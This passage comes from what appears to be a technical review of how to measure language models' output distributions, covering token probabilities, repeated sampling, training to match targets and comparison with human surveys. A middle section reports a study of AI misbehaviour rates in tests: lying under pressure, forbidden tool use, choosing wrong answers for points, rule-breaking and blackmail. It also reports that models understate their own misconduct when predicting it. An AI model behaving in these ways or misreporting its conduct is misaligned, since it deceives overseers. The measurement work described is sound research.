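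Those models are old and were poor at following format instructions, but a newer one shows a different problem. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) found that the aligned Gemma 4 31B gave its most likely opening token an average probability of 0.995 on school mathematics problems. When forced to begin with less likely tokens, down to the 20th most probable, the model solved nearly as many problems. The 0.995 therefore reflects how the model usually starts its replies and has little to do with its confidence in its solution. In the base version, the opening probabilities were more spread out, and accuracy fell from 70% with the most likely opening token to 55% with the 20th.

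Starting the reply with "Answer:", as Lin did, skips any opening words the model might write before its answer. But the resulting distribution is conditional on the reply starting with "Answer:", and the model may not start that way when an ordinary user asks.

### Refusals

Rescaling over a fixed set of options removes anything outside the set, including refusals. If a model would refuse 60% of the time, choose A 30% and choose B 10%, the rescaled distribution is 75% A and 25% B. This describes the model's choices when it answers, but leaves out that it refuses more often than it answers.

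The smallest Llama 2 model refused to answer up to 51.4% of Wang and colleagues' opinion questions and every question in the "moral scenarios" part of the knowledge test. One option still has the highest first-token probability for each of those questions, so a researcher who looked only at these probabilities would not know that the model had refused.

### Models that reason first

A reasoning model writes a long working text before its answer, and a different working text can lead to a different answer. The probability of an answer is therefore

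P(answer) = Σ P(r) × P(answer | r)

where the sum runs over every reasoning text r that the model could write. At the point where the answer appears, the token probabilities give only the last factor, for the one text that the model happened to write.

For example, suppose a model's reasoning concludes "oak" in 70% of runs and "maple" in the other 30%, and the model then assigns a probability of 0.99 to the conclusion it reached and 0.01 to the other. Any single run gives "oak" a probability of either 0.99 or 0.01, but the correct probability across runs is 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.01, or about 0.70.

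Nobody can compute the full sum, because even two plausible tokens at each of 100 steps would give about 10³⁰ texts. A researcher can sample some reasoning texts and average the answer probabilities, but that is a form of repeated sampling. For one reasoning model, Lin left the reasoning block empty. This makes the calculation possible, but it measures what the model would answer without reasoning, which may differ from what it answers in normal use.

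### Access and cost

The companies behind leading closed models have mostly withdrawn log-probabilities or never offered them. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, released in September, supports neither log-probabilities nor a custom temperature. Users also can't turn off its reasoning, so log-probabilities for its final answer would be of limited use anyway.

Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* is a guide for developers who call Claude models through OpenAI's software. The service ignores their requests for log-probabilities and always leaves that field in the reply empty. Claude 5 models also reason by default, and the reply doesn't include the reasoning.

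Google introduced log-probabilities for Gemini on its Vertex AI platform in July 2025 (Dong, 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*), but users have since reported that some newer models don't return them. On Google's developer forum, J_Kvt, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, reports getting none from Gemini 3.1 Pro or 3.6 Flash, although the older Gemini 2.5 Flash still returned them. In another thread, *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a user quotes the error message "Logprobs is not supported for this model" for previews of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro that had returned log-probabilities until that day. These reports don't establish whether Google made the change deliberately.

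Services that do return log-probabilities usually give only the few most probable tokens. In *D-Models and E-Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2026) got the top five tokens from the models they accessed online and assigned zero probability to the rest. This was safe for their tasks, which had at most nine options, because the top five had nearly all the probability. It would be useless for measuring the tail of a long list of options.

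In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026) wanted a distribution over 300 American airports as travel destinations. They estimated that reading one from token probabilities would take 300 to 900 forward passes (single runs of the text through the model). Each airport's three-letter code may take several tokens, and the software has to follow each code's tokens separately. They considered this infeasible at the scale of their study and asked the models to state the distributions instead.

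The estimate is for a simple, slow method. A single pass gives the probability of every possible first token, and codes that begin the same way can share computation. Lin's software processed each interview once and then scored all the possible answers in a few passes. In the prompts Lin tested, the log-probabilities matched those from the slow method to within 0.0001. Scoring 300 airports is therefore practical for someone running an open model on their own hardware. For most closed models, the difficulty is access, which more computing power doesn't solve.

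### Wagner and Abend's argument

The problems so far concern how to read the probability of an answer correctly. Wagner and Abend argue that even a correct reading should not be used as the probability of an event in the world. Their example is a coin that lands on heads more than half the time, say 60%.

They start by distinguishing between estimating a distribution and choosing a response. A good estimate for this coin is 0.6 for heads and 0.4 for tails, but someone who has to call the next toss must pick a side.

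If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, always calling heads gives the highest accuracy, 60%. Someone who called heads on a random 60% of tosses and tails on the rest would be right only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time. A model that maximises accuracy should therefore assign a probability of 1 to "heads", even if it has a perfect estimate of the coin's bias.

The next premise is that post-training teaches models to choose responses. Demonstrations consist of good responses, and rewards score one response at a time, so the average reward is highest when the best response gets all the probability. The penalty for moving away from the base model works against this. If the premise is right, the token probabilities of a model that has learned to respond well shouldn't match event probabilities. Many researchers have found that aligned models' token probabilities are overconfident. Wagner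 and Abend call it a category error to judge token probabilities against event probabilities, because the two were never supposed to match.

If the user asks for the probability itself, however, "60%" is the accurate response. Choosing the best response then no longer conflicts with giving the right distribution, so Wagner and Abend conclude that people who want event probabilities should ask for them explicitly.

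They reject base models' token probabilities for a different reason: text is a biased record of events. For instance, language models tend to describe bananas as green, presumably because people seldom mention that a banana is yellow.

The coin argument is sound for questions that have a right answer and are scored only on correctness. It doesn't explain why a model asked to name a state says California 95% of the time, since Ohio would be just as correct. For open-ended prompts, the concentration on one answer has to come from something else, such as raters' preferences or a narrow set of demonstrations.

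The premise about post-training also applies better to training on rewards than to training on demonstrations. Fine-tuning on demonstrations uses the same kind of loss as pretraining, so if the writers had called heads 60% of the time, the best-fitting model would give "heads" a probability of 0.6. The probabilities would concentrate only if the writers had been trying to predict the toss correctly. For base models answering factual questions, Nakkiran and colleagues found that the frequencies of sampled answers were well calibrated, so token probabilities can contain good information about what is true.

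This conclusion establishes only that asking a model for a probability has the right goal. The model can still have a poor estimate or report it badly. Wagner and Abend accept that stated probabilities are often poorly calibrated, although they cite one comparison in which stated probabilities did better than token-based ones. They expect that ordinary post-training can improve the reports, whereas removing a bias towards "heads" from the token probabilities would require changing the training data or the loss.

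### What the token probabilities do describe

Token probabilities can be useful without estimating anything about the coin, because they describe exactly how likely the model is to write each reply. With a fixed prompt, a temperature of 1 and no filter on the tokens, a reply with a probability of 0.95 will come up in about 95% of runs, because the software samples from those same probabilities.

Gu and colleagues had eight models write out long lists of random digits, then compared each digit's average token probability with its share of the finished list. The two differed by at most 0.04. Sampling nearly guarantees this agreement, so the comparison is mainly a check that the reported probabilities are the ones used for sampling.

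In their experiment, some models, including Qwen 2.5, put over 90% of the probability on a single digit at almost every step, but the favoured digit kept changing and the finished list roughly followed the requested proportions. A token's probability depends on everything already written, so the probabilities at one step can differ greatly from the distribution over the whole list.

A model's token probabilities for the same prompt can change with the software that runs it. When Lin ran a compressed version of Qwen2.5 7B with a different program, a median of 21% of its decisions about patients changed. Anyone who uses token probabilities to check a stated distribution should take both from the same installation.

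The two sides are answering different questions. Suppose a model puts 0.98 on "heads" when it has to call the toss of the 60% coin, but states 60% when asked for the probability. The stated figure is the correct chance of the coin landing on heads, and the token probability is irrelevant to that question. As an estimate of how often the model will call heads, however, the stated figure is 38 percentage points too low, because the token probability is the correct figure for that.

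Huang and colleagues found the same contrast in a real model. When they asked Llama 3.3 70B to choose one destination from Indianapolis at temperature 1, it chose Chicago O'Hare in 97% of 300 calls and Chicago Midway in the rest. Its stated distributions covered 34 airports. They interpret the calls as showing the model's single best choice and the stated distributions as showing its beliefs about all the options. That fits Wagner and Abend's argument, but mode collapse would produce the same pattern. Only data on real travellers could show how well the stated distributions estimate where people fly.

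## Repeated sampling as the reference

Anyone who can send prompts to a model can measure its sampled distribution by running the same prompt many times and counting the replies. This works for closed models, long answers and models that reason before answering, all of which are hard to handle with token log-probabilities. The drawback is sampling error, which matters most for rare replies, which people often use distribution prompts to find.

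### What has to stay fixed

Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026) describe the basic procedure in *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*. The researcher fixes the prompt and settings such as temperature, runs the task N times in fresh sessions, sorts the replies into outcomes and divides the count for each outcome by N. The resulting distribution describes that model with that prompt and those settings.

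The exact wording of a question can greatly change the distribution of a model's answers. Jang and colleagues asked four small aligned models five open-ended survey questions, such as what they considered the most important problem, 200 times each. Using a randomly chosen paraphrase for each call raised the entropy of the answers (a measure of how evenly they are spread) by an average of 0.98 nats, equivalent to about 2.7 times as many equally common answers. Varying only the spacing and punctuation had almost no effect. A stated distribution could therefore match a model's answers to one wording but not the average of its answer distributions over ten wordings.

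The sampling temperature should normally be 1, because the frequencies then estimate the model's own probabilities. A different temperature makes sense if the goal is to measure how a product behaves at its usual settings. At temperature 0, 200 runs give little more information than one.

Researchers also have to sort the model's stated answers and its sampled replies by the same rule. Suppose a model states 20% for "oak" and 10% for "white oak", but the researcher counts both as oak when sorting the samples. If oak makes up 30% of the samples, comparing the labels gives a total variation distance of 0.1 even though the model was exactly right. Garcia-Lorite and Merino sorted their replies by hand and recommend validating the sorting rule as part of the measurement.

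Some replies don't fit any outcome. Jang and colleagues excluded these replies. Arabi and colleagues also excluded them in their tests, but reported how many there were. Without that count, a model that gives a valid answer in only half of its runs can look the same as one that always does.

The standard formulas for sampling error assume independent runs. Garcia-Lorite and Merino note that users of a closed model can't verify this assumption. For instance, a provider could reuse a stored reply or update the model halfway through the experiment.

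### How many runs are enough?

If an answer has probability p, its share of N independent runs has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/N). If p is 30%, 200 runs give a standard error of 3.2 percentage points, so the measured share will usually fall between 24% and 36%.

Rare behaviour is much harder to measure. The chance that N runs all miss a behaviour with probability p is (1 − p)^N. If none of the runs shows the behaviour, the upper 95% limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

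p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N), or about 3/N.

If a reply never appears in 200 runs, the 95% upper limit on its probability is about 1.5%. A model that states 1% for that reply could easily be right, because a reply with a 1% probability has a 13% chance of not appearing in 200 runs.

| Runs | Upper 95% limit if no run shows the behaviour | Chance of seeing a 1-in-1,000 behaviour at least once |
|---|---|---|
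| 50 | 5.8% | 5% |
| 200 | 1.5% | 18% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 95% |

Measuring how often a behaviour occurs also takes far more runs than seeing it once. If it occurs at a rate of 1 in 1,000, a researcher would need about 100,000 runs to get the standard error down to a tenth of that rate.

In the US-state experiment by Zhang and colleagues, Claude named Ohio once in 500 direct answers, which gives a 95% interval from 0.005% to 1.1% for Ohio's probability. Any stated probability in that range would be consistent with the data, although the top is more than 200 times the bottom. Claude never named 47 of the states, so the upper limit on their combined probability is 0.6%. A stated distribution with a long tail gives them far more than that. The 500 runs were therefore plenty to show that such a distribution didn't describe Claude's direct answers at the experiment's temperature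 of 0.7, but far too few to rank the states in the tail.

More runs don't correct sorting errors. Suppose a behaviour occurs in 0.1% of replies, and a grader catches every case but also flags 1% of the replies without it. More runs will only bring the measured rate closer to about 1.1%, eleven times the true rate.

### Behaviour too rare to count

Researchers can study rarer behaviour with importance sampling, which concentrates runs where the behaviour is more likely and corrects for this afterwards. For example, if a model opens its reply with "Honestly" 1% of the time, a researcher could force that opening in 200 runs. If 20 of them showed the behaviour, replies with that opening would contribute 0.01 × 0.10, or 0.1%, to the behaviour's overall probability. In 200 ordinary runs, there would be only an 18% chance of seeing even one reply with both the opening and the behaviour.

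This requires access to token probabilities and a good guess about which opening the behaviour usually follows. If the behaviour mostly follows some other opening, the estimate will be far too low, and the error won't be detectable from the data.

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compares importance sampling with a method that fits a distribution to the model's internal scores and extrapolates into the tail. The models were small and always output the most probable token, so all the randomness came from the inputs. Importance sampling did better than extrapolation, and both beat plain sampling.

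Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) studied much larger models in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They estimated the probability that each prompt in a small test would produce an unwanted behaviour. The highest of these probabilities rose predictably with the number of prompts, so they could forecast the highest probability among up to 1,000 times as many prompts. The forecast depends on the upper tail of the distribution of these probabilities continuing in the same way.

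Both papers are mainly about finding rare failures across many inputs. To check a stated probability of 0.1% for one fixed prompt, a researcher still needs token probabilities, a well-chosen importance sample or thousands of runs.

### When the prompt supplies the distribution

Jang and colleagues used repeated sampling to test whether GPT-4o could follow a distribution given in the prompt. They tried seven targets and made 200 separate calls for each, at temperature 1.

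| Target in the prompt | Share of GPT-4o's most common answer | TV from the target |
|---|---|---|
| Always 5 | 100% | 0.00 |
| 5 (70%), 4 (30%) | 100% | 0.30 |
| A (70%), B (30%) | 100% | 0.30 |
| 1 (50%), 5 (50%), never 2, 3 or 4 | 100% | 0.50 |
| Three options: 50%, 30%, 20% | 98% | 0.48 |
| Five options: 40%, 30%, 15%, 10%, 5% | 100% | 0.60 |
| Five options with 20% each | 94% | 0.74 |

The instruction did affect GPT-4o's answers. The model never chose the forbidden numbers, and when Jang and colleagues moved the 70% probability from A to B, it switched from always answering A to always answering B. It seems to have responded to the distribution by picking the most probable option.

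The token probabilities fit this explanation. With no target in the prompt, GPT-4o's log-probabilities for A and B differed by 6.5 nats, making the more likely token about 665 times as probable as the other. Adding the 70/30 target increased the gap to 14.75 nats, a ratio of about 2.5 million to 1. With other targets, the gap ranged from 3.75 to more than 16 nats.

Wagner and Abend's argument about the biased coin predicts this behaviour if post-training has taught the model to give the single best response. But it doesn't explain GPT-4o's choices when no answer was better than another. When asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, GPT-4o chose 42 in 78% of calls. When told not to pick 42, it chose 37 in 52% of calls.

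Because of this weakness, asking the model to generate a random number first does not solve the problem. In one version of the prompt, the model had to generate a random number between 0 and 1 and answer A if it was below 0.7. Across 200 calls, its numbers ranged only from 0.23 to 0.65, so the correct conversion gave A every time.

GPT-5.4 was much less collapsed. Excluding the target that required a single answer, its most common answer made up between 46% and 94.5% of calls, depending on the target. When asked 200 times for a random number from 1 to 100, it gave 59 different numbers, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the number 47 every time.

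### Where the collapse comes from

To see whether post-training causes the problem, Jang and colleagues compared three base models with their aligned versions on five other targets: a fair coin, a 70/30 choice and three distributions over five options.

| Model | Average TV, base version | Average TV, aligned version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.20 | 0.54 |

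A model that always gave the most probable answer would average 0.54 on these targets, the same as the aligned Qwen model. In the one exception to the general pattern, the aligned Llama model was nearly perfect on the 70/30 choice, with a TV of 0.02, while its base version scored 0.15.

The OLMo-2 family has a public copy of the model after each stage of training. Its average TV was 0.236 for the base model, 0.321 after training on demonstrations, 0.411 after preference training and 0.442 after training on rewards. The damage therefore began with the demonstrations, as it did for poem diversity in Tulu 3. Each stage built on the one before, so these figures don't show how much damage preference training or rewards would do alone.

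Part of the gap could have come from the prompts, because the base models' prompts included three worked examples and the aligned models' prompts included none. Jang and colleagues therefore ran another test that kept the prompt with examples and changed only the model's weights. They took the difference between the aligned and base weights of Qwen2.5 and added varying amounts of it to the base model. The average TV rose from 0.198 with none of the difference to 0.459 with all of it, and to 0.519 with 125%. So most of the gap remains when the prompt is the same.

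Continued pretraining, mainly on code, didn't have this effect. A version of Qwen2.5 trained this way scored 0.168, slightly better than the original base model's 0.203.

### Describing a target that is already in the prompt

The same researchers then tried ten prompts on GPT-4o. Eight asked for a single draw, with additions such as feedback on its past errors or a step-by-step method, and their average TVs ranged from 0.43 to 0.52. The other two asked for a list of draws or for the probabilities, and both averaged 0.03.

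The 0.03 for the probabilities, which the model only had to copy, reflects sampling error rather than mistakes in copying. Jang and colleagues scored these probabilities by having a computer make 200 draws from them, and even a perfect copy would average about 0.04 by this method.

The list takes slightly more work, because the model has to turn 70% and 30% into about 14 As and 6 Bs. It did this by following a plan. Ten lists for the same target had nearly the same order, which wouldn't happen if the model drew each entry independently. When the list had only one entry, the errors returned, with total variation distances from 0.30 to 0.60.

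"A 70%, B 30%" would have been off by 30 percentage points as a forecast of GPT-4o's own answers. The prompts in the survey experiments by Jang and colleagues, by contrast, contained no target, so the stated distributions had to come from the model.

### Training the samples to match

Developers can change how the model samples instead of correcting the stated distribution. Arabi and colleagues did this with a form of reinforcement learning that generates a group of replies to each prompt and makes those with above-average rewards more likely.

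No single reply is right or wrong. If a coin should land heads 30% of the time, "heads" and "tails" are both valid draws, and only a group of replies can have the wrong proportions. Giving every reply in the group the same score doesn't work, because then none is above average and the model learns nothing.

Their solution rewards each reply according to how rare its outcome is in the rest of the group:

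reward = 2 × (target probability of the outcome − its share of the other replies)

Suppose 45 of 64 replies are "heads" when the target is 30% "heads". For each "heads" reply, 44 of the other 63 are also "heads", so the reward is 2 × (0.30 − 0.70), or −0.80. For each "tails" reply, 18 of the other 63 are also "tails", so the reward is 2 × (0.70 − 0.29), or about +0.83. Training therefore makes "tails" more common. As the proportions approach the target, the rewards shrink towards zero.

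The size of the reward matters for rare outcomes. A simpler version gave a reply +1 if its outcome was too rare in the group and −1 if it was too common. This worked about as well on most targets but failed on distributions with many unlikely outcomes. In a group of 64, an outcome with a target of 0.1% is too rare if none of the other 63 replies has it and too common if one does. A target of 1% gives the same rewards, so the model can't learn the difference between the two.

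After about an hour of training on one graphics processor, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct was much better at sampling. For the coin with a 0.5% chance of heads, its probability of heads fell from 67.8% to 4.1%, which is still about eight times the correct value. On types of distribution that it hadn't seen in training, the median excess TV (the part of the distance that sampling error can't explain) fell from 0.589 to 0.376. Using the best temperature for each target instead, which required knowing the answer, reduced it to 0.478.

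Training directly on the target probabilities fitted the training examples better, but it lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by 10 points and on an instruction-following test by 23. With the new reward, neither score changed by more than 1.6 points. A separate run on urn draws and survey answers reduced the excess TV on new prompts of the same kinds by 80% to 92% and lowered the knowledge score by 2.1 points.

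The title *Sample What You Say* refers to the model's ability to name a distribution's type and parameters, but the model can't accurately write out the probabilities. When Arabi and colleagues used verbalized sampling, the untrained model's written probabilities had a median total variation distance (TV) of 0.71 from the target, as inaccurate as its samples. The training target is the distribution described in the prompt, and the reward doesn't use the probabilities the model writes out.

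### One airport or thirty-four

The airport experiment by Huang and colleagues had no target in the prompt either. At temperature 0.2, Llama 3.3 70B was asked 300 times to choose one airport for a traveller from Indianapolis, and it chose Chicago O'Hare every time. Even at temperature 1, the entropy of its choices was only 0.18 bits. The distribution it stated had an entropy of 4.25 bits, about the same as a uniform distribution over 19 airports.

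Changing the temperature made almost no difference to the gap between the choices and the stated distribution. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between them was 0.64 at temperature 0.2 and 0.61 at temperature 1. This measure averages the KL divergences of the two distributions from their midpoint and, with base-2 logarithms, runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap.

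Most of that gap can't be sampling error. An airport with a true probability of 5% would have less than a one-in-a-million chance of never appearing in the 300 choices at temperature 1. The stated distribution doesn't predict which airport this model names when it has to name one.

The stated distribution may instead be an estimate of where people fly, but other models gave very different estimates. On the same scale from 0 to 1, the distributions stated by the 70B and 405B Llama models differed by about 0.5 on average across 20 traveller profiles. Even if both distributions were estimates of what travellers do, at least one would have to be quite inaccurate.

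### Predicting rates of behaviour

An outcome can also be a kind of behaviour, such as lying or giving in to pressure. The reference is then the rate at which a model behaves that way across many test situations. Blandfort and Pawar measured such rates and asked the models to predict them.

They tested nine models from six labs. They ran the three largest (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) with and without reasoning and treated each setting as a separate model, which makes twelve in all. The nine evaluations measured:

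- demographic bias in decisions such as loans and parole
- use of forbidden tools under pressure
- accuracy on a knowledge test
- abandoning a correct answer when the user disagrees
- choosing a wrong answer because it earns more points
- breaking an airline's rules for an insistent customer
- handing that customer over to a human
- lying under pressure
- blackmail and other serious misconduct in extreme scenarios

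Each evaluation had several conditions, each with its own rate. In the evaluation of how often a model abandons correct answers, the conditions were 57 academic subjects, and a model might give in more often on law than on physics. Blandfort and Pawar used 34 of the subjects to choose their prompts and then scored the predictions once, on the other 23.

In the simplest version, the model read a description of the situation and predicted how many times out of 100 it would act in the way described. The score was the correlation between predicted and measured rates across the conditions. A model could therefore score well by predicting higher rates where it misbehaved more often, even if all its predictions were too low. A model that gave the same number for every condition scored zero. Llama 3.3 70B did this when it predicted that it would never abandon a correct answer, whatever the subject.

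| Source of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's measured rates |
|---|---|
| The model on itself, from a description | +0.04 |
| The model on capable AI agents in general, from a description | +0.16 |
| The model on itself, shown its measured rates in other conditions | +0.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 on the model, shown the same rates | +0.28 |
| The model on itself, shown the exact test items | +0.24 |
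| The model on capable AI agents in general, shown the exact test items | +0.28 |
| Other models on themselves, shown the exact test items (averaged) | +0.35 |
| Other models' measured rates (averaged) | +0.53 |

More information improved the predictions, but asking about the model itself didn't. The best predictor was the average behaviour of other models under the same conditions, which requires no questions to the model being predicted. Computing that average means running the whole evaluation on the other models, so it isn't an easy substitute for measurement. The result mainly shows how much of the pattern the models share.

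The tested model's sampled rates on one set of scenarios were a surprisingly poor guide to its rates on another. For each condition, GPT-5.5 wrote 25 new scenarios from the same description, and the tested model's rates on these had an average correlation of +0.14 with its rates on the original items. The extreme misconduct scenarios were an exception, at +0.56. A sampled rate for "lying under pressure" can therefore depend heavily on how the scenarios are written, just as answers to an open question depend on its wording.

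### Is the prediction about the model itself?

A low correlation could mean that the measured rates were too noisy to predict. With 20 questions per subject, for example, a measured rate of 30% has a standard error of 10 percentage points. Blandfort and Pawar therefore estimated a noise ceiling for each model and evaluation, which is the correlation a perfect predictor would get. They excluded cases where noise made up more than half of the variation or where the model never misbehaved. The median self-prediction reached 0% of the ceiling from a description and 27% from the exact items. The average of other models' rates reached 69%, so the behaviour was predictable even though the models mostly failed to predict their own.

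A positive correlation also doesn't prove self-knowledge, because a model might only be predicting which situations tend to bring out the behaviour in any AI assistant. To test this, the researchers compared each model's predictions about itself with the measured behaviour of every model. With the exact items, the predictions correlated at +0.27 with the model's own behaviour and +0.25 with the behaviour of the others. If the models had been using information specific to themselves, the first correlation should have been clearly higher.

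They also gave models each other's records. A model predicted its own remaining behaviour from its measured rates no better than it predicted another model's from that model's rates, so the useful information was in the record, and any capable model could extract it.

Self-predictions made with the exact items showed a small sign of something more specific. They still correlated with behaviour at +0.12 (95% interval 0.05 to 0.20) after accounting for what the other models' average predicted. However, a model could get this result without knowing anything about itself, by reading the items carefully and noticing something that the average misses.

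How much the null result means depends on the evaluation. Models largely agreed on which subjects were hard, so only about 4% of the reliable variation in accuracy was specific to a model, and self-knowledge could add almost nothing. For breaking the airline's rules, about 97% of the reliable variation was specific to a model. But in that evaluation the model saw only the start of a long conversation, so it could have failed because it couldn't predict how the conversation would develop, even if it had self-knowledge.

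Larger models didn't do noticeably better. On the four evaluations that allowed a fair comparison, the three frontier models scored 0.02 higher than the smaller models when predicting their own responses from a description. The interval, from −0.12 to +0.17, is too wide to rule out a real improvement. Blandfort and Pawar had set out 13 expected outcomes before scoring the final test. Nine held, one held in part, and three failed, including the expectation that the results would rule out all but a very small advantage for the larger models.

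### The flattering shift

Asking models about themselves, instead of about AI agents in general, changed their answers. On the six evaluations where a high rate means misconduct, it lowered the predicted rates by 0.15 when models were given a description and by 0.09 when they were given the exact items. The largest shift, 0.32, was for choosing wrong answers to earn points. On the knowledge test, where a high rate reflects well on the model, models predicted rates 0.07 higher for themselves, so asking about themselves didn't simply make them more cautious about giving high numbers. Blandfort and Pawar added this comparison after seeing the test results, so it is weaker evidence than the outcomes they had specified in advance.

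Many of the models' answers about themselves were flat denials. In a check with the six smaller models, 72% of the predictions they made about themselves from a description were exactly zero, compared with 49% when the question was about AI agents in general but otherwise the same. The models may have understood "would you?" as a question about their principles and "how often would an AI assistant?" as a request for an estimate. The same interpretation could affect any prompt that asks a model how likely it is to misbehave.

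Blandfort and Pawar recommend the general question because it is less biased and predicts at least as well. It removes most of the systematic understatement, but its errors in individual conditions are just as large. For predictions from a description, the average absolute error was 0.27 for the general question and 0.25 for the question about the model itself. For predictions from the exact items, the errors were 0.24 and 0.23.

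### Can training teach self-prediction?

Four models were also fine-tuned on records of their own bias towards answering "yes", measured as how much more often a model endorsed something when "yes" was the endorsing answer than when "no" was. All four became better at predicting this bias in new categories of questions. DeepSeek V4 Flash, for example, went from a correlation of −0.17 to +0.72. But the training also changed the bias, by an average of 0.27 for Llama 3.3 70B, so the records no longer matched the model's behaviour. The improvement didn't carry over broadly to other evaluations.

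Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a rate across many situations is hard to report because no single run of the model contains it. But when a model answers one prompt, the computation that produces the answer could also supply information about that answer. This is consistent with Nakkiran and colleagues' finding that base models could learn to output the distribution of their own answers to a mathematics problem. A model might therefore be able to learn how often it would answer "oak" to "Name a tree" even if it can't say how often it would lie under pressure.

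## Human survey data as the reference

A stated distribution can also describe how people would answer, and researchers usually check it against a survey. In most comparisons so far, the probabilities that general-purpose models state are closer to human data than the models' individual answers are. But surveys contain errors, and a model that describes people well may behave quite differently from them.

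### From a questionnaire to a distribution

The shares of respondents who chose each option in a fixed-choice survey question can serve as a reference distribution. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (Jo, 2026) gives an example from OpinionQA, a dataset of 1,506 questions from the Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel surveys. One question was how much priority the federal government should give to increasing spending on education. 53.8% of respondents called it a top priority, 34.0% called it important but not a top priority, 8.2% called it a lower priority, and 3.9% opposed it. A model that stated 50%, 35%, 10% and 5% would have a total variation distance (TV) of about 0.04 from those shares.

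The shares often need weighting, because the people who respond may differ from the population. If a survey reaches 60 women and 40 men in a population with equal numbers of each, and 45 of the women and 10 of the men choose A, the unweighted share for A is 55%. Weighting each woman's response by 50/60 and each man's by 50/40 lowers the share to 50%.

A researcher also has to decide whose answers to use as the reference. OpinionQA records respondents' party, sex, race and other attributes, so the reference can be the answers of Republicans or of women. GlobalOpinionQA separates answers by country, using questions from the World Values Survey and Pew's Global Attitudes Survey.

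For open-ended questions, some researchers use answers collected for the American game show *Family Feud*, which surveys 100 people on each question. Asked to name something people read besides books, 49 said magazines, 43 newspapers, 4 road signs and 2 billboards. As with "Name a tree", someone has to decide which answers count as the same. Jo grouped a small model's generated answers by meaning and found that for about 30% of the questions, none of the model's answers matched any human answer.

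### Stated probabilities, sequences and tokens

*Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) compares three ways of getting a distribution from a model: reading the token log-probabilities of the option letters, asking for a sequence of 30 letters in one reply (such as "ABBBA…"), and asking for the percentages directly.

They used 100 questions each from OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA, plus a new dataset in which 346 people rated how likely they were to read various books. The prompts asked the models to answer as a particular group. Half of the prompts only named the group, and the other half also gave the group's actual answer shares for the five most similar questions. The average total variation distances from the human data were as follows.

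| Model | Stated percentages | 30-letter sequence | Token log-probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 0.226 | 0.325 | not available |
| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.550 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.244 | 0.328 | 0.495 |
| Claude Haiku | 0.254 | 0.309 | not available |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.455 |

Giving every option the same probability would score 0.363. The stated percentages and the sequences beat that for every model, and the raw token probabilities never did.

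However, when Meister and colleagues rescaled the token probabilities with a temperature, GPT-4's score improved from 0.550 to 0.273, slightly better than the score for its sequences. Rescaling can't change which option is most probable, so GPT-4's main problem was that it put too much probability on that option. Llama 3's score improved only to 0.469.

Meister and colleagues call the difference between the first two columns the knowledge-to-simulation gap:

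gap = TV of the sequence / TV of the stated percentages − 1

The gap ranged from 9% for GPT-3.5 to 44% for Claude Opus. Rounding and chance could explain some of it, because 30 letters can't represent most distributions exactly. Even 30 random draws from the human shares had an average TV of 0.115 from those shares. The gap also understates the problem for anyone who simulates respondents one at a time, since a model that writes 30 letters in one reply can plan the whole list.

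The best scores in the table are not especially impressive. On the American questions and the books, GPT-4's stated percentages had an average TV of 0.204, compared with 0.250 for crowd workers who guessed how other people would answer. Meister and colleagues point out that nobody would base social science on such guesses, and that people are known to be poor at predicting the views of the opposing party.

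The models also relied on stereotypes. When a prompt named only the group, simulated Democrats had a 25% chance of being "very likely" to read a book, compared with 12% for real Democrats. Giving the models real answers to similar questions greatly reduced this error.

### One stated distribution or a hundred personas

Many social scientists simulate a survey by describing a different imaginary respondent in each prompt and pooling the answers. Jang and colleagues compared this method with a single request for the distribution of answers. They tested GPT-4o on 100 OpinionQA questions with five-point answer scales. For the first method, they described 100 imaginary respondents by race, sex, age, education, income and party.

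The average total variation distance from Pew's results was 0.46 for the pooled answers and 0.22 for the single stated distribution. The verbalized sampling prompt scored 0.23, so the wording of the request hardly mattered.

Jang and colleagues checked whether the personas were a poor match for the people who took each survey. They drew 100 real respondents for each question, using Pew's survey weights, and gave GPT-4o those respondents' attributes. The total variation distance was 0.48, no better than before.

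The more likely cause is the collapse in sampling, which also affects personas. When each combination of persona and question was run 50 times, 57% of the combinations produced the same answer every time. Real people with the same six attributes disagree. Suppose 60% of people in every demographic group choose A and 40% choose B. A model that always gives the most likely answer for the persona will choose A for all 100 personas, however well they match the population. The pooled result is then 100% A, with a TV of 0.4, even if the model has learned the 60/40 split perfectly.

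Varying the option order, question wording and persona position between calls spread the answers out and reduced GPT-4o's TV to 0.36. For Llama 3.1 8B, this method did slightly better than asking for the distribution (0.28 against 0.29), but it did clearly worse for the two Qwen models tested.

Even on the 25 questions that GPT-4o described worst, its stated distributions had an average TV of 0.34, compared with 0.49 for the pooled personas. Stated distributions may therefore be the better choice even on questions where the model knows little about public opinion.

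### Games and personality tests

*BehaviorBench* extends the comparison to newer models and to data other than opinions. Its nine distribution tasks cover moves in economic games, answers to a personality test, and traits such as age. It scores them by Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move along a scale to turn one distribution into the other.

For the simulated distributions, the researchers prompted each model many times, usually with information about one person, and pooled the answers. For the stated ones, they asked a single question about the whole population. These are the results for people's first moves in the games, on a scale from 0 to 100:

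| Model | Simulated | Stated |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.3 | 5.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.9 | 6.5 |
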